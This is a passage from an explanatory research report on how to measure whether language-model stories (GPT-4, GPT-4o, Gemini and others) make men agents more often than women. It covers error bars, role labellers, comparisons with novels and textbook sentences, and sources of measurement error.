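| Log odds ratio | +0.81 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

Agency bias gives men a modest lead of 13%, but the same fact about the same stories can be expressed as women being patients twice as often as men, which sounds like a serious imbalance. The log ratio has the same problem. The difference and the log odds ratio keep their size whether the researcher counts agents or patients, and the difference is much easier to explain. For short stories by a language model, the difference is probably the best single number, provided that the two rates appear next to it, since ten points between 80% and 90% may not mean the same as ten points between 10%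 and 20%. Better still, a study can print the four totals (male agents, male patients, female agents and female patients) so that readers can compute any of these measures.

### How wide should the error bars be?

Any of these numbers would change if the model wrote a new batch of stories. *evalci*, a software library for analysing tests of language models, exists because researchers often ignore this variation. According to *evalci* (2026), two tests of the same model with random sampling can differ by more than the gap a study reports between two models.

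The usual formula for the uncertainty of a rate assumes that observations are independent, but mentions within the same story usually aren't. If a story follows a woman through her day, she will be the agent in nearly every sentence. In an extreme case, 100 stories each mention a woman ten times. She is always the agent in half of the stories and always the patient in the other half, so female agentivity is 50%. If the researcher treats the 1,000 mentions as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 3 percentage points either side. But all ten mentions in a story have the same role, so there are only 100 independent observations, and the correct interval is about 10 points either side.

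Real stories lie somewhere between this case and full independence. Evan Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, explains how to find out where. The formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for questions that come in groups carries over directly to mentions that come in stories. Score each mention of a woman as 1 if she is the agent and 0 if she is the patient, call the average s̄ and the number of mentions n, and write SE for the standard error, which is roughly half the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval. Then

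SE²(clustered) = SE²(naive) + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum runs over all pairs of different mentions within the same story, with each pair taken in both orders. If mentions in a story tend to have the same role, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the naive formula was fine. When Miller applied this to reading tests with several questions about each passage, the corrected error was 3.05 times the naive one for one test and only 1.10 times for another, so there is no standard allowance that a researcher can add without doing the sum.

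The formula deals with one rate at a time. A gap involves two, and they are connected: "Paul thanked Maria" adds an agent to the men's total and a patient to the women's in one go. It is simpler to resample, a technique known as the bootstrap. Miller thinks it unnecessary for plain averages but accepts it for complicated estimates, and a ratio of two ratios surely qualifies. With 500 stories, the procedure goes like this:

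1. For every story, write down its male agents, male patients, female agents and female patients.
2. Draw 500 stories at random from the 500, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some turn up twice or more and others not at all.
3. Add up the four counts over the drawn stories and compute the gap.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times, sort the gaps, and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is an approximate 95% interval.

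Each draw selects a whole story, which preserves the correlations between mentions in the same story, including those between mentions of men and women. Drawing single mentions would lose these correlations and again make the interval too narrow.

The number of stories therefore matters more than the number of mentions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using the standard confidence intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. Resampling wouldn't fix this in a study of twenty stories, because they are too small a sample of what the model might have written.

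Luo and colleagues handled the dependence among mentions within a text by treating each novel as a single observation and testing whether the average score of the 79 novels differed from zero. Novels by the same author may still resemble one another, though, and the averaged ratio still biases the test slightly upward. Su and colleagues report their agency rates without intervals. Their stories are also grouped by place, since GPT-4 wrote 30 stories about a man and a woman for each of 62 places, 1,860 in all. Stories set in the same place, such as a kitchen, may share a plot. If the question is only how GPT-4 writes about those 62 places, a researcher can resample the stories within each place. To generalise to other places, the researcher has to resample the places, each with all its stories, and the sample size is then 62.

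## What has role labelling found in text written by language models?

Direct evidence seems to come from only one published study, *SPAGBias* (Su and colleagues, April 2026), which used a semantic role labeller to compare men with women in stories written by a language model. All the stories come from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and the roles take up only a few paragraphs of a long paper on another subject.

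### Stories set in 62 places

The paper is mainly about geography. Feminist geographers have described how societies treat streets and workplaces as men's territory and the home as women's. Su and colleagues tested whether language models repeat this pattern. They listed 62 places in a city, 43 public (such as a bus stop, a hospital and a mosque) and 19 private (such as a kitchen, a garage and a walk-in closet). They then asked six models many times whether men or women were more likely to be in each place. GPT-4 refused to answer about a quarter of the time, but its answers leaned significantly towards one gender in 55 of the 62 places.

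For the stories, the team used only GPT-4, with three prompts. Each prompt requested a story of no more than 30 words about a man in a given place, a woman in that place, or a man and a woman interacting there. GPT-4 wrote 30 stories for every combination of prompt and place, 5,580 in all. Each prompt produced 570 stories set in private places and 1,290 set in public ones.

These are the "agency rates" that the team drew from the role labels. The last three columns are not in the paper. They follow from its rates by simple arithmetic, if an agency rate is the same thing as agentivity:

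| Stories | Men | Women | Difference | Agency bias | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One character, private place | 0.8135 | 0.5138 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 4.1 |
| One character, public place | 0.8003 | 0.5044 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| Man and woman, private place | 0.9527 | 0.7825 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 5.6 |
| Man and woman, public place | 0.9282 | 0.6780 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 6.1 |

Men are well ahead in every row. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because even if each story counted as a single observation, the 95% interval around each difference would extend only about five points either side.

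In the stories about one character, each gender's rate changes by only about one point between private and public settings. This is surprising, because the setting strongly affected which gender GPT-4 named when the team asked it directly. A model can apparently associate kitchens with women and still write about a woman in a kitchen much as it writes about a woman at a bus stop.

When a man and a woman share a story, both are agents more often than in stories about one character. Whether the gap between them narrows depends on the measure. The difference and the agency bias are smaller in shared stories, but the odds ratio is larger. In private places, women alone are patients 2.6 times as often as men alone (49% against 19%), while women in shared stories are patients 4.6 times as often as the men beside them (22% against 5%). Su and colleagues write that men overwhelmingly dominate the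 agent roles in shared stories, which fairly describes the men's rates. But women are also agents more often in shared stories than alone, by 17 points in public places and 27 in private ones, so GPT-4 does not make women more passive when a man is present.

### What is an "agency rate"?

All of this depends on what the rates measure, but Su and colleagues never define the rates. An agency rate can't be a gender's share of all agents, because the published rates for the two genders in shared stories add up to far more than 1.

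Nor can it be the share of all stories in which the character is an agent at least once. There are 570 stories about a man in a private place. If he were an agent in 463 of them, the rate would be 0.8123, and if he were an agent in 464, it would be 0.8140. The published rate of 0.8135 lies between the two, so no whole number of stories gives it. (It could still be a share of stories if some dropped out first, for example because the labeller found no role for the man.)

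The most likely reading is therefore the ratio that Luo and colleagues use for novels, agents divided by the sum of agents and patients. But on this reading, a woman who is the only character in the prompt is a patient about half the time, even though the story may contain nobody else who could act on her. Strangely, she is a patient less often when the prompt also includes a man, who could act on her.

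The breadth of ARG1 may explain part of this, since it includes people who fall or arrive as well as people whom somebody pushes. The paper's six sample stories, each about one character, suggest another reason. In all three stories about women, the woman's body, outline or feelings are at some point the subject of a verb, which never happens in the three stories about men. In GPT-4's story about a woman in a beauty salon, "her tense shoulders relaxed" and hair falls around her face before she smiles. In the terrace story, a woman dances and then her silhouette pirouettes. In the hospital story, a woman writhes and her exhaustion turns into a smile. In the stories about men, one man clutches an armrest and another struggles against his hospital bindings.

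Six stories that the team chose to illustrate vocabulary are too few to establish a pattern, but they show why the matching rule matters. Under Luo and colleagues' rules, "her tense shoulders" doesn't count as the woman, because the phrase ends in "shoulders". A looser rule that accepts any phrase containing "her" would count her as a patient, so frequent descriptions of women's bodies would lower women's agency rate. Su and colleagues give no matching rule, so a reader cannot tell whether this happened.

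The paper also calls the men's agency "significantly higher" without showing a significance test. It names the labeller's file, which dates from November 2020, but not the version of the AllenNLP library used to run it, which affects how "is" and "was" are treated. It reports no comparison of the ARG0 and ARG1 labels, or of the genders, with human judgments. Its robustness checks vary the prompt's wording, the amount of randomness and the model's size, but only for the question about who is likelier to be in a place. The stories were all generated with one wording of each prompt, one randomness setting and one model. The paper gives no link to its code, so readers can't fill these gaps by reading it.

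None of this shows that the gap is false, since only a large and one-sided error could create a 30-point difference from nothing. But the rates are better evidence that GPT-4 wrote differently about men and women than of how much more active the men it wrote about were.

### Leaders who are patients, observers who are agents

Su and colleagues also measured who takes charge, and here the men's lead mostly disappears. They gave each of the 1,860 shared stories to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and asked it to assign one of four narrative roles to the man and one to the woman:

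- A leader starts or directs the main action (3 points).
- A supporter takes part but follows or assists someone else (2 points).
- An observer is present but stays out of the main activity (1 point).
- A dependent relies on the other person for help, guidance or protection (no points).

Here are the results, with the paper's counts turned into percentages:

| Characters | Leader | Supporter | Observer | Dependent | Mean score |
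|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, private places | 44.0% | 17.4% | 37.7% | 0.9% | 2.05 |
| Women, private places | 35.1% | 37.0% | 27.5% | 0.4% | 2.07 |
| Men, public places | 31.3% | 12.3% | 50.4% | 6.0% | 1.69 |
| Women, public places | 36.0% | 25.7% | 32.0% | 6.3% | 1.91 |

The mean scores are nearly equal in private places and favour women in public ones. But in the same stories, men's agency rate is 17 points higher than women's in private places and 25 points higher in public ones.

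The two measures can disagree because a role labeller takes one verb at a time and labels even an onlooker as an agent, while GPT-4o's labels depended on who drove the story as a whole. An invented example shows the difference: "On the subway, a woman played the violin. A man listened, smiled and watched her." The man is the agent of three verbs and the patient of none, so his rate is 1. The woman is the agent of "played" and the patient of "watched", so hers is 0.5. By the four definitions, however, she is the leader and he is an observer.

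Half of the men in the public stories are observers. If many of them are watching the woman, as Mulvey described men doing in film, their watching would raise the men's agency rate and lower the women's, even though the women remain in charge of the scene. Su and colleagues could check this by listing the verbs for which men are the ARG0 and women the ARG1, but they do not publish such a list.

The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. The team's instructions to GPT-4o include an example story in which a man on a bus offers a woman his seat, and she declines and brushes his hand. The instructions class him as the leader and her as the supporter because he started the interaction. In a count of roles, he is the agent of one verb ("offered") and she is the agent of two ("declined" and "brushing"). She isn't the patient of "offered" either, because he offers the seat.

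The mean score also hides differences in the roles men and women take. In private places, men are more often leaders and more often observers than women are, while women are about twice as likely as men to be supporters. These differences cancel out only because the scoring, by convention, puts a supporter exactly one point below a leader and one above an observer. Despite the nearly equal means, Su and colleagues read the private stories as traditional, with men leading and women supporting.

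The narrative roles are better documented than the agency rates. Two linguistics researchers labelled 100 entries independently, agreed on 93 and settled the rest by discussion. The paper reports their agreement as 0.914 after correction for chance. It puts chance agreement at 18.3%, when with four labels it should be at least 25%, but correcting this barely changes the score. GPT-4o matched the researchers' final labels in 95 of the 100 entries. That 95% applies only to the four narrative roles, not to the agent and patient labels, which came from a different program.

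The only example in the instructions has a man as the leader, which is a weakness. If this influenced GPT-4o at all, it probably made men leaders more often, so it cannot explain why women are leaders more often than men in public.

### Counting subjects in longer stories

The closest thing to a second study uses grammar instead of semantic roles. *From Individuals to Interactions* (Xu and Wang, 2025) tested six models that accept both text and images, several of them from 2025. Each prompt asked for a story of around 500 words about a man and a woman with common American names. It described their relationship, for example "one is the class monitor and the other is the classmate", but left the model to assign the positions. Half of the 1,440 prompts were about conflict and half about cooperation, and each came with a picture of two people that gave no obvious clue to their relationship.

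Xu and Wang used spaCy's parser, a program that works out the grammatical links between words, to find the subject, verb and object of each clause. They then counted how often each named character was the subject. These are the averages per story, with the gap from a second run in which the models got the text without the picture:

| Model | Man as subject | Woman as subject | Gap | Gap without picture |
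|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.87 | 6.90 | +0.97 | +1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.03 | 4.93 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 5.40 | 5.31 | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 4.84 | 4.81 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Janus-Pro 7B | 2.53 | 2.62 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 2.58 | 2.89 | −0.31 | −0.41 |

Only Gemini has a large gap in favour of men, who are subjects about 14% more often than women in its stories. The gap is widest when the two characters differ in rank or do business with each other. In stories about a hierarchy, men are subjects 8.30 times on average and women 6.82 times. In Phi-4's stories, women are subjects more often than men. The gap is small for the other four models, and for three of them it reverses when the picture is removed, so there is little reason to think it is meaningful.

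GPT-4o's near-parity seems to clash with the 30-point gap that Su and colleagues found in GPT-4. The models and prompts differ, but the two measures could give these results even on identical stories. Suppose a man and a woman are each the agent five times, but he is the patient once and she is the patient five times. His agentivity is 0.83 and hers is 0.50, close to the GPT-4 rates for stories about one character. A count of subjects in active sentences would show no gap. Xu and Wang's parser extracts objects, but their score doesn't count them, so it doesn't measure how often each character is acted upon.

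The count probably also misses most actions. About ten subjects per story is very few for 500 words, probably because the count includes characters mentioned by name but leaves out "he" and "she". If so, it partly measures which character the model refers to by name more often.

Xu and Wang ran a check on their parser that Su and colleagues did not report for their labeller. They swapped the male and female names, pronouns and common nouns in the finished stories, ran the parser again, and credited each count to the original character. The characters' actions had not changed, so a perfect parser would have given the same result, but the average gap over the six models fell from +0.130 to −0.002.

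If the program adds a fixed bonus for male words, the original gap is the real gap plus the bonus, and the gap after the swap is the real gap minus the bonus. The real gap is then about 0.06 and the bonus about 0.07, so roughly half of the apparent male advantage came from the software. Without Gemini, the original average would have leaned slightly towards women. Xu and Wang publish the check only for all six models combined, so it is unclear how much of Gemini's gap would remain.

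Another control compares mixed pairs with pairs of the same gender, using the four open models and two of the four kinds of relationship. In stories about two women, one character was the subject an average of 1.54 more times than the other, and in stories about two men the difference was 1.66. One character thus tends to be the subject more often whatever the genders. In mixed pairs the difference rose to 2.31, although the same models show little overall preference for men or women. The models seem to divide the subjects less evenly when the characters differ in gender, but they favour the man in some stories and the woman in others, so the differences largely cancel out in an average over all the stories.

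As in the GPT-4 stories, the result differs when a language model judges who takes charge. Xu and Wang had other models decide which character did more to resolve the conflict or lead the cooperation. They report a correlation with gender, which converts easily into a share because every story in the calculation has exactly one main character. In GPT-4o's stories, the main character was a woman 73% of the time according to one judge, a Mistral model, and 63% according to another, GLM-4. In Gemini's stories the figures were 66% and 58%, even though men were the subjects more often. These judgments are less reliable than those in *SPAGBias*. When four people labelled 100 of the stories, the judges agreed with the majority on the main character only about 70% of the time. Still, with either judge, the main character was more often a woman than a man in all six models' stories.

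Asking for fairness had mixed effects on the gender gap in the number of subjects. Xu and Wang tried a system instruction which said, among other things, that each main character should initiate actions and make decisions. Gemini's gap fell from 0.97 to 0.38, but the two Qwen models' gaps in favour of men grew from about 0.1 to 0.24, and Phi-4's gap in favour of women grew from 0.31 to 0.46.

### Models that nobody has labelled

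No study seems to have applied semantic role labelling to stories by a model released in 2025 or 2026. There doesn't even seem to be a published count of subjects by gender for any model newer than Xu and Wang's six. It is unclear whether the gap in GPT-4's stories has grown, shrunk or vanished in its successors.

Researchers have used role information on model text before, but as input for inferring the social implications of events. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021), GPT-2, a much earlier OpenAI model, wrote 9,796 very short stories from titles. One program identified each protagonist's gender from the pronouns and each character's role in every sentence, and another used the roles to make the inferences. The protagonist was male in 3,619 stories and female in 2,078. The program assigned no gender in the other 4,099, mostly because the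 narrator was "I" or "we". A count of agents would lose these stories too, which is a good reason to ask for a man or a woman in the prompt, as Su and colleagues did.

More recent work on gender in model stories mostly looks at other features. *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories* (2025) studies characters in depth in a small sample, without automatic labels. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how the vocabulary of a children's story changes when the prompt says it is for a daughter instead of a son. Both approaches can reveal differences in what men and women do, but neither yields a rate to compare with GPT-4's 0.80 and 0.50.

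Indirect evidence gives one reason to expect a gap in other models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly 12 models associate different kinds of words with men or women. Verbs were more male-associated than nouns by 0.29 standard deviations (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42), and adverbs by 0.33. A model that associates words for actions with men may also tend to make men the ones who act. But the gender associated with isolated words does not determine who does what in a story, and GPT-4o's equal numbers of male and female subjects are a reason not to assume that it does.

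A count of roles can also miss the most obvious imbalance, which is that one gender rarely appears. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) studies gender in animal stories written by AI, and ScienceAlert's headline about it described female characters as "virtually absent". Agentivity is a rate per mention, so it does not fall when a model leaves women out. If ten stories contain nine male bears and one female bear, and she acts as often per mention as they do, the agency bias is zero.

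## How do gaps in model text compare with those in human writing?

In GPT-4's stories, men's agentivity is between 17 and 30 percentage points higher than women's. But language models learn from human writing, and people also write stories in which men do more and women have more done to them. To judge whether GPT-4 is worse, we need to know how large the gap is in human text. Researchers have measured it in novels and in the sentences linguists invent to illustrate grammar.

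### Seventy-nine popular novels

The novels that Luo and colleagues scored are the most direct comparison, because both teams used AllenNLP's version of the same role labeller. Luo and colleagues started with the 100 books that, as of August 2023, were most downloaded from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly out-of-copyright books. They dropped those published before 1800, which left 79 novels, some translated and most from between 1840 and 1940.

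These are their average scores. The p-value is the probability of getting an average at least this far from zero if the true average were zero:

| Novels | Number | Mean agency bias | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79 | 0.067 | below 0.001 |
| Written by men | 54 | 0.090 | below 0.001 |
| Written by women | 23 | 0.014 | 0.66 |
| Narrated by a man as "I" | 22 | 0.144 | below 0.001 |
| Narrated by a woman as "I" | 9 | 0.095 | 0.135 |

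So in the average novel, men's agentivity is about 7% higher than women's. The highest score for any one novel was 0.521.

Luo and colleagues conclude that novels written from a male perspective systematically objectify women, and that novels from a female perspective show no significant objectification of either gender. The agency scores only partly support this. The nine novels with female narrators have a slightly higher average than the novels by men, and that average probably fails to reach significance because there are only nine novels. Testing each group against zero also doesn't show whether the groups differ. In a rough comparison using the published averages and p-values, novels by men and by women differ by between 1.9 and 2.4 standard errors, which is borderline. Novels with male and female narrators differ by less than one standard error, so there's no good evidence that the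 narrator's gender matters.

The narrators' scores are also hard to interpret because the method ignores the word "I". When a male narrator says "I saw her", the woman counts as a patient but he doesn't count as an agent. Such sentences therefore lower women's measured agentivity without raising men's.

Luo and colleagues also found that women's agentivity was higher in novels that mention women more often, while men's agentivity had no such relationship with mentions of men. They suggest that only the most important women in a novel are as active as men, whereas even minor male characters are active. The gap may therefore reflect who gets the leading parts.

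### Who acts on whom, 1850 to 2010

Stuhler was able to test that idea on a much larger collection: 87,531 works of fiction by about 40,000 authors, held in US university libraries. He used grammar instead of role labels, and he counted only what characters do to each other:

1. BookNLP identifies the characters and predicts their genders.
2. A parser finds the clauses in which one character acts on another. In "A kisses B", A is the agent. Passives are reversed, so A is also the agent in "B is kissed by A". The rules include "A talks to B" and "A gives B a book", where a count of ARG0 and ARG1 would miss B.
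3. For each pair of characters with at least five such acts between them, subtract the woman's share of the acts from the man's.

In Virginia Woolf's *The Years*, for example, there are ten acts between Eleanor and her brother Martin. Eleanor performs eight of them, so the pair scores 20 − 80, or −60. The full collection has 568,302 pairs of a man and a woman, with an average of 14.8 acts per pair.

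In the average book, men perform 53.6% of the acts between men and women, and women perform 46.4%. Stuhler estimates that the true gap is about 0.8 percentage points larger, because the software sometimes gets a character's gender wrong.

The gap nearly halved between 1850 and 2010. It narrowed in the late nineteenth century, then widened again for much of the twentieth, with women's share lowest in the 1950s and 1960s. It narrowed quickly from the 1970s, reached about 5 points around 1990, and has been stable since.

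Part of the gap arises because men tend to be more important characters, and more important characters tend to be more active. Stuhler measured importance in three ways, including the number of acts a character takes part in and how far the character links otherwise separate parts of the cast. He estimated that the gap would be only 18.7% smaller if the man and the woman in each pair were equally important.

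The author's gender matters more clearly here than in the 79 novels. Both men and women give male characters the larger share of acts, but in some periods the gap in men's books is about three times that in women's. With importance held constant, the gap is 1.7 points larger in books by men. In books by authors on lists of recommended feminist writers, the gap averages only 0.6 points, though these writers vary a lot and the effect is barely significant.

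The gap also depends on the kind of act. For physical acts such as pushing and kissing, it reached 19 points in the mid-nineteenth century, or roughly three acts by men for every two by women. Men also commit most villainous acts, such as killing and abusing, and their share was almost as high around 2000 as in 1850. Emotions are the exception, since women loved, hated and missed men about as often as the reverse, or slightly more often, until the 1940s.

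Stuhler's overall result is equivalent to an agency bias of about 0.155. Every act he counts has one man and one woman in it, so whenever one is the agent, the other is the patient. Men's agentivity is therefore 53.6% and women's 46.4%, and the bias is 0.536/0.464 − 1. This is more than twice the average for the 79 novels, but the collections are different, and the counts also differ because Luo and colleagues include acts that affect nobody else.

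### John hit Mary

Linguists make up sentences to show how grammar works, and critics have long accused them of reusing the same few patterns, such as John hitting someone and Mary being hit. These sentences are useful for comparison because they are very short and the writer can put anyone in any role.

Macaulay and Brice (1997), in *Don't touch my projectile*, found that virtually all syntax textbook authors favoured men as subjects and agents. They studied one textbook in full and a random 200 sentences from each of ten others, published between 1969 and 1994. Luo and colleagues calculated an agency bias of 1.012 from Macaulay and Brice's figures for one textbook. Men's agentivity in that book was twice women's, a far larger gap than in any of the 79 novels.

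Kotek, Dockum and colleagues, in *Gender bias and stereotypes in linguistic example sentences*, did the same for three leading journals from 1997 to 2018. They extracted every example sentence, and 24 students labelled the people in them by hand. Among the 17,676 people with a clear gender, men outnumbered women by 2.1 to 1. Here is how the roles divide:

| Role | Men | Women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
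| Agent | 6,336 | 2,754 | 30% |
| Experiencer | 2,572 | 1,160 | 31% |
| Patient | 2,195 | 1,159 | 35% |
| Recipient | 458 | 339 | 43% |

If we count only agents and patients, men's agentivity is 74% and women's is 70%, an agency bias of 0.055. (Luo and colleagues got 0.067 from an earlier version of the study.) A role labeller would put most of the experiencers under ARG0, and adding them to the agents lowers the score to 0.040. Leaving them out and counting recipients alongside patients raises it to 0.088. So even without software errors, scores for the same hand-labelled sentences can differ by a factor of two, depending on which roles we count. Women are 32% of all the people with a clear gender, and their share is furthest from that among recipients, which a count of ARG0 and ARG1 normally omits.

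The main imbalance in these sentences is in how often women appear. This improved by about 5 percentage points over the two decades, but Kotek and colleagues attribute the change to a rise in women's share of objects, while their share of subjects stayed flat.

They also found that the gap between men and women varies by topic, which a single rate over all the sentences would hide. In violent sentences, 83% of the people are men, but men and women are subjects at nearly the same rate (72% and 69%). In romantic or sexual sentences, there are as many women as men, but 76% of the men are subjects, compared with 59% of the women.

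Studies of fairy tales look more at what characters do than at how often they do it. In *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, Toro Isaza and colleagues listed each character's events in order and found gender differences in both the events and their order. Luo and colleagues summarise this and similar work on films and Wikipedia as showing that women more often initiate events involving family, appearance and sexuality, while men more often initiate events involving work and violence. *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (2022) reports a similar pattern, with women consistently portrayed as weak and men as powerful or brutal.

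### Is GPT-4 worse than the novelists?

Here are the human scores beside those for the GPT-4 stories from Su and colleagues, in order of agency bias. A dash means that Luo and colleagues give only the final score:

| Text | Men's agentivity | Women's agentivity | Agency bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal examples (Kotek and colleagues) | 74% | 70% | 0.055 |
| 79 novels, average (Luo and colleagues) | – | – | 0.067 |
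| Acts between men and women in fiction (Stuhler) | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.155 |
| GPT-4, a man and a woman | 93–95% | 68–78% | 0.22–0.37 |
| 79 novels, highest (Luo and colleagues) | – | – | 0.521 |
| GPT-4, one character | 80–81% | 50–51% | 0.58–0.59 |
| One textbook (Macaulay and Brice) | – | – | 1.012 |

GPT-4's stories about one character show a larger gender gap than the most one-sided of the novels, and its stories about a man and a woman show a much larger gap than the average novel. The human-written textbook has a larger gap than either set of stories. Human writing varies so widely that whether GPT-4 appears to exaggerate the gap depends on which human texts we compare it with.

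The novels are a poor match for the stories. Most are at least a century old, while GPT-4 wrote in 2020s English. Men and women share a plot in the novels but appear in separate texts in the one-character stories. The measures may also differ, even though the labeller is the same, because Su and colleagues don't give their counting rules.

Length matters too, because a novel has room for dialogue. Suppose that, excluding verbs of speech, men are agents in 80 of 100 mentions and women in 50 of 100, which gives an agency bias of 0.60. Now add 100 cases of "he said" and 100 of "she said". Men are agents in 180 of 200 mentions and women in 150 of 200, so the score drops to 0.20, although the rest of the text is unchanged. A 30-word story has room for very little dialogue, so it could easily score higher than a novel by a writer with the same habits.

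### What it would mean to amplify a bias

Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, defines over-amplification as a model learning small differences between people and making them much larger in its output. In the best-known early example, *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) studied programs that predict several connected labels for an image at once, such as the activity shown and the gender of the person doing it. When the training images had a gender bias, the programs' labels had a stronger one.

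It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose that in the training text, when one colleague rescues another, the rescuer is a man 60% of the time. A program that always gives the likeliest answer will make the rescuer a man 100% of the time. A language model usually picks at random instead, and a setting called temperature controls how much it favours the likelier options. At temperature T, an option with probability p gets a weight of p^(1/T). At a temperature of 1 the man's share stays at 60%, but at 0.5 it becomes

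0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 69%

and near zero it approaches 100%.

This effect appears in the answers to Su and colleagues' questions about places. They scored how one-sided each model's answers were, from 0 (men and women equally often) to 1 (always the same gender). The average over six models was 0.74 at a temperature of 1, 0.86 at 0.5 and 0.98 at 0. They generated all their stories at a temperature of 1, though, so this effect can't explain the gap in agency.

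Su and colleagues also argue that models amplify real-world differences, but their evidence is weak and concerns places rather than agents. In a Chicago survey, 72% of women and 52% of men had used a professional salon, yet the models gave men an average probability of only 0.6% for beauty salons. They acknowledge that the survey asked whether people had ever used a salon, so it doesn't give the mix of customers. A bigger problem is that they asked the models whether men or women were *more likely* to be there. If 40% of customers are men, the right answer is still "women" every time, so a probability near zero for "men" may only reflect high confidence in that answer.

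OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so nobody can yet say whether the model amplified that text's gender gap in agent roles. Comparing GPT-4's stories with other human writing can show whether its gap is larger than the gap in a particular group's writing, but not what caused the difference.

### The same prompts for people and models

The closest thing to such a test is Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024), in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*. They started from 272,600 stories that users of the website Reddit had written in response to about 97,000 prompts, and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write another 206,226 for the same prompts. They didn't label roles. Instead, they scored words and phrases about each protagonist for qualities such as activity and power. The table gives the gap between male and female protagonists in stories told in the third person, in standard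 deviations over all the stories:

| Quality | Gap in human stories | Gap in GPT-3.5 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Active rather than passive | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| In control | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Powerful | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Huang and colleagues describe the biases of people and the model as similar, and both biases are in the same direction. But the model's gap is larger in every row and for the three other qualities they scored, such as words about appearance. All of these gaps are small, so the model seems to slightly amplify a mild bias.

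Even that may be too strong. When a prompt had a male or female protagonist, GPT-3.5 mostly kept the gender, while people changed it more often. The model's stories about women therefore come largely from prompts about women. If the prompt writers put women in more passive situations, the model's gap would include more of their bias than the human gap would. Comparing men and women within the same prompt would avoid this.

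Wan and Chang (2024), in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, make a stronger claim, that model text is more gender-biased than human text. They trained a classifier to tell assertive sentences from caring ones, and used it on biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. In all three, the largest difference between men and women was in text by a model. But the comparison is between the worst of three models and a single human collection, and the human texts describe different people from those in the prompts. Wan and Chang could find no public collection of human-written reference letters, so they used letters that a language model had written from detailed biographies. The classifier was also trained on sentences that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, so it may recognise assertiveness better in a model's style than in a student's.

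Some evidence points the other way. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) compared stories that people and GPT models wrote from the same prompts about a human who creates an artificial human. The human stories mostly kept to the traditional cast, in which only the artificial human is female. GPT-4 did so in 11 of 20 stories for one prompt and only 2 of 20 for the other. The sample is small, and the comparison covers which roles men and women are given, not who acts on whom, but it suggests that a model can be more stereotyped than people in one respect and less in another.

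A fair comparison of agent roles would combine the best parts of these designs:

1. Choose prompts that people have already answered, preferably before chatbots were common, so that the human stories really are human.
2. Have the model answer the same prompts at the same length. Set aside stories told by "I", or find the narrator's gender and count it.
3. Run the same labeller on both sets with the same matching rules, and check a sample of each by hand in case the labeller does better on a model's tidier prose.
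4. Work out the extra gap, (male − female agentivity in model stories) − (male − female agentivity in human stories), and resample whole prompts to get its error bars.
5. Split the human stories for each prompt into two groups and compute the same number between them, to see how large an "extra gap" turns up between two sets of people.

Huang and colleagues used a split like the one in the last step for their own scores, and found that human stories resembled each other much more closely than they resembled GPT-3.5's. They published their stories and code, and the role labeller is free. To run this study, a researcher would mainly need to generate stories from a current model, since GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

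## How much of a gap could the measurement itself produce?

A gap between men and women means little unless the method counts both in the same way. Several programs process a story before it is scored. One finds the people, another assigns their genders and a third labels the roles. Luo and colleagues warn that agency bias may change with the version of each program. Some of the programs' errors create a gap where none exists, while others hide a real one.

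### Patients whom nobody acts on

The biggest problem may arise even without software errors, because PropBank labels many people ARG1 when nobody is acting on them. *English PropBank Annotation Guidelines* (Bonial, Bonn and colleagues, 2015) reserves ARG0 for participants who cause the event or feel something. In doubtful cases, annotators ask whether the event comes from inside the participant. Blushing and trembling do, so a person who trembles should be ARG0, even though trembling is involuntary. Breaking needs an outside cause, so in "The window broke" the window is ARG1.

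Here are some sentences about a woman. Nobody acts on her in any of them:

| Sentence | Label for "she" | A simple count records |
|---|---|---|
| She was radiant. | ARG1 | a patient |
| She fell in love. | ARG1 | a patient |
| She died. | ARG1 | a patient |
| She returned to the city. | ARG1 | a patient |
| She perished. | ARG0 | an agent |
| She trembled. | ARG0 | an agent |
| She loved him. | ARG0 | an agent |

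"Die" and "perish" mean the same thing, but the University of Colorado's PropBank labels the person who dies ARG1 for "die" and ARG0 for "perish" (with a tag marking the role as patient-like). Choosing "perished" over "died" therefore raises a character's measured agentivity. "She" is also ARG0 in "She was dying to meet him", because PropBank treats wanting something badly as a separate sense of "die".

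The labels for love are just as inconsistent. Someone who loves is ARG0, but the University of Colorado's entry for "fall" labels someone who falls in love ARG1. One of its hand-labelled examples comes from the summary of a play in which an "obdurate ruler" falls in love with a novice nun and demands that she sleep with him to save her brother. The ruler is ARG1 of "falls", even though he has power over her.

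Verbs of feeling can also hide a real difference. In "She feared him", she counts as the agent and he as the patient, although he may be threatening her. If a writer describes what men do and what women feel, both will score as agents.

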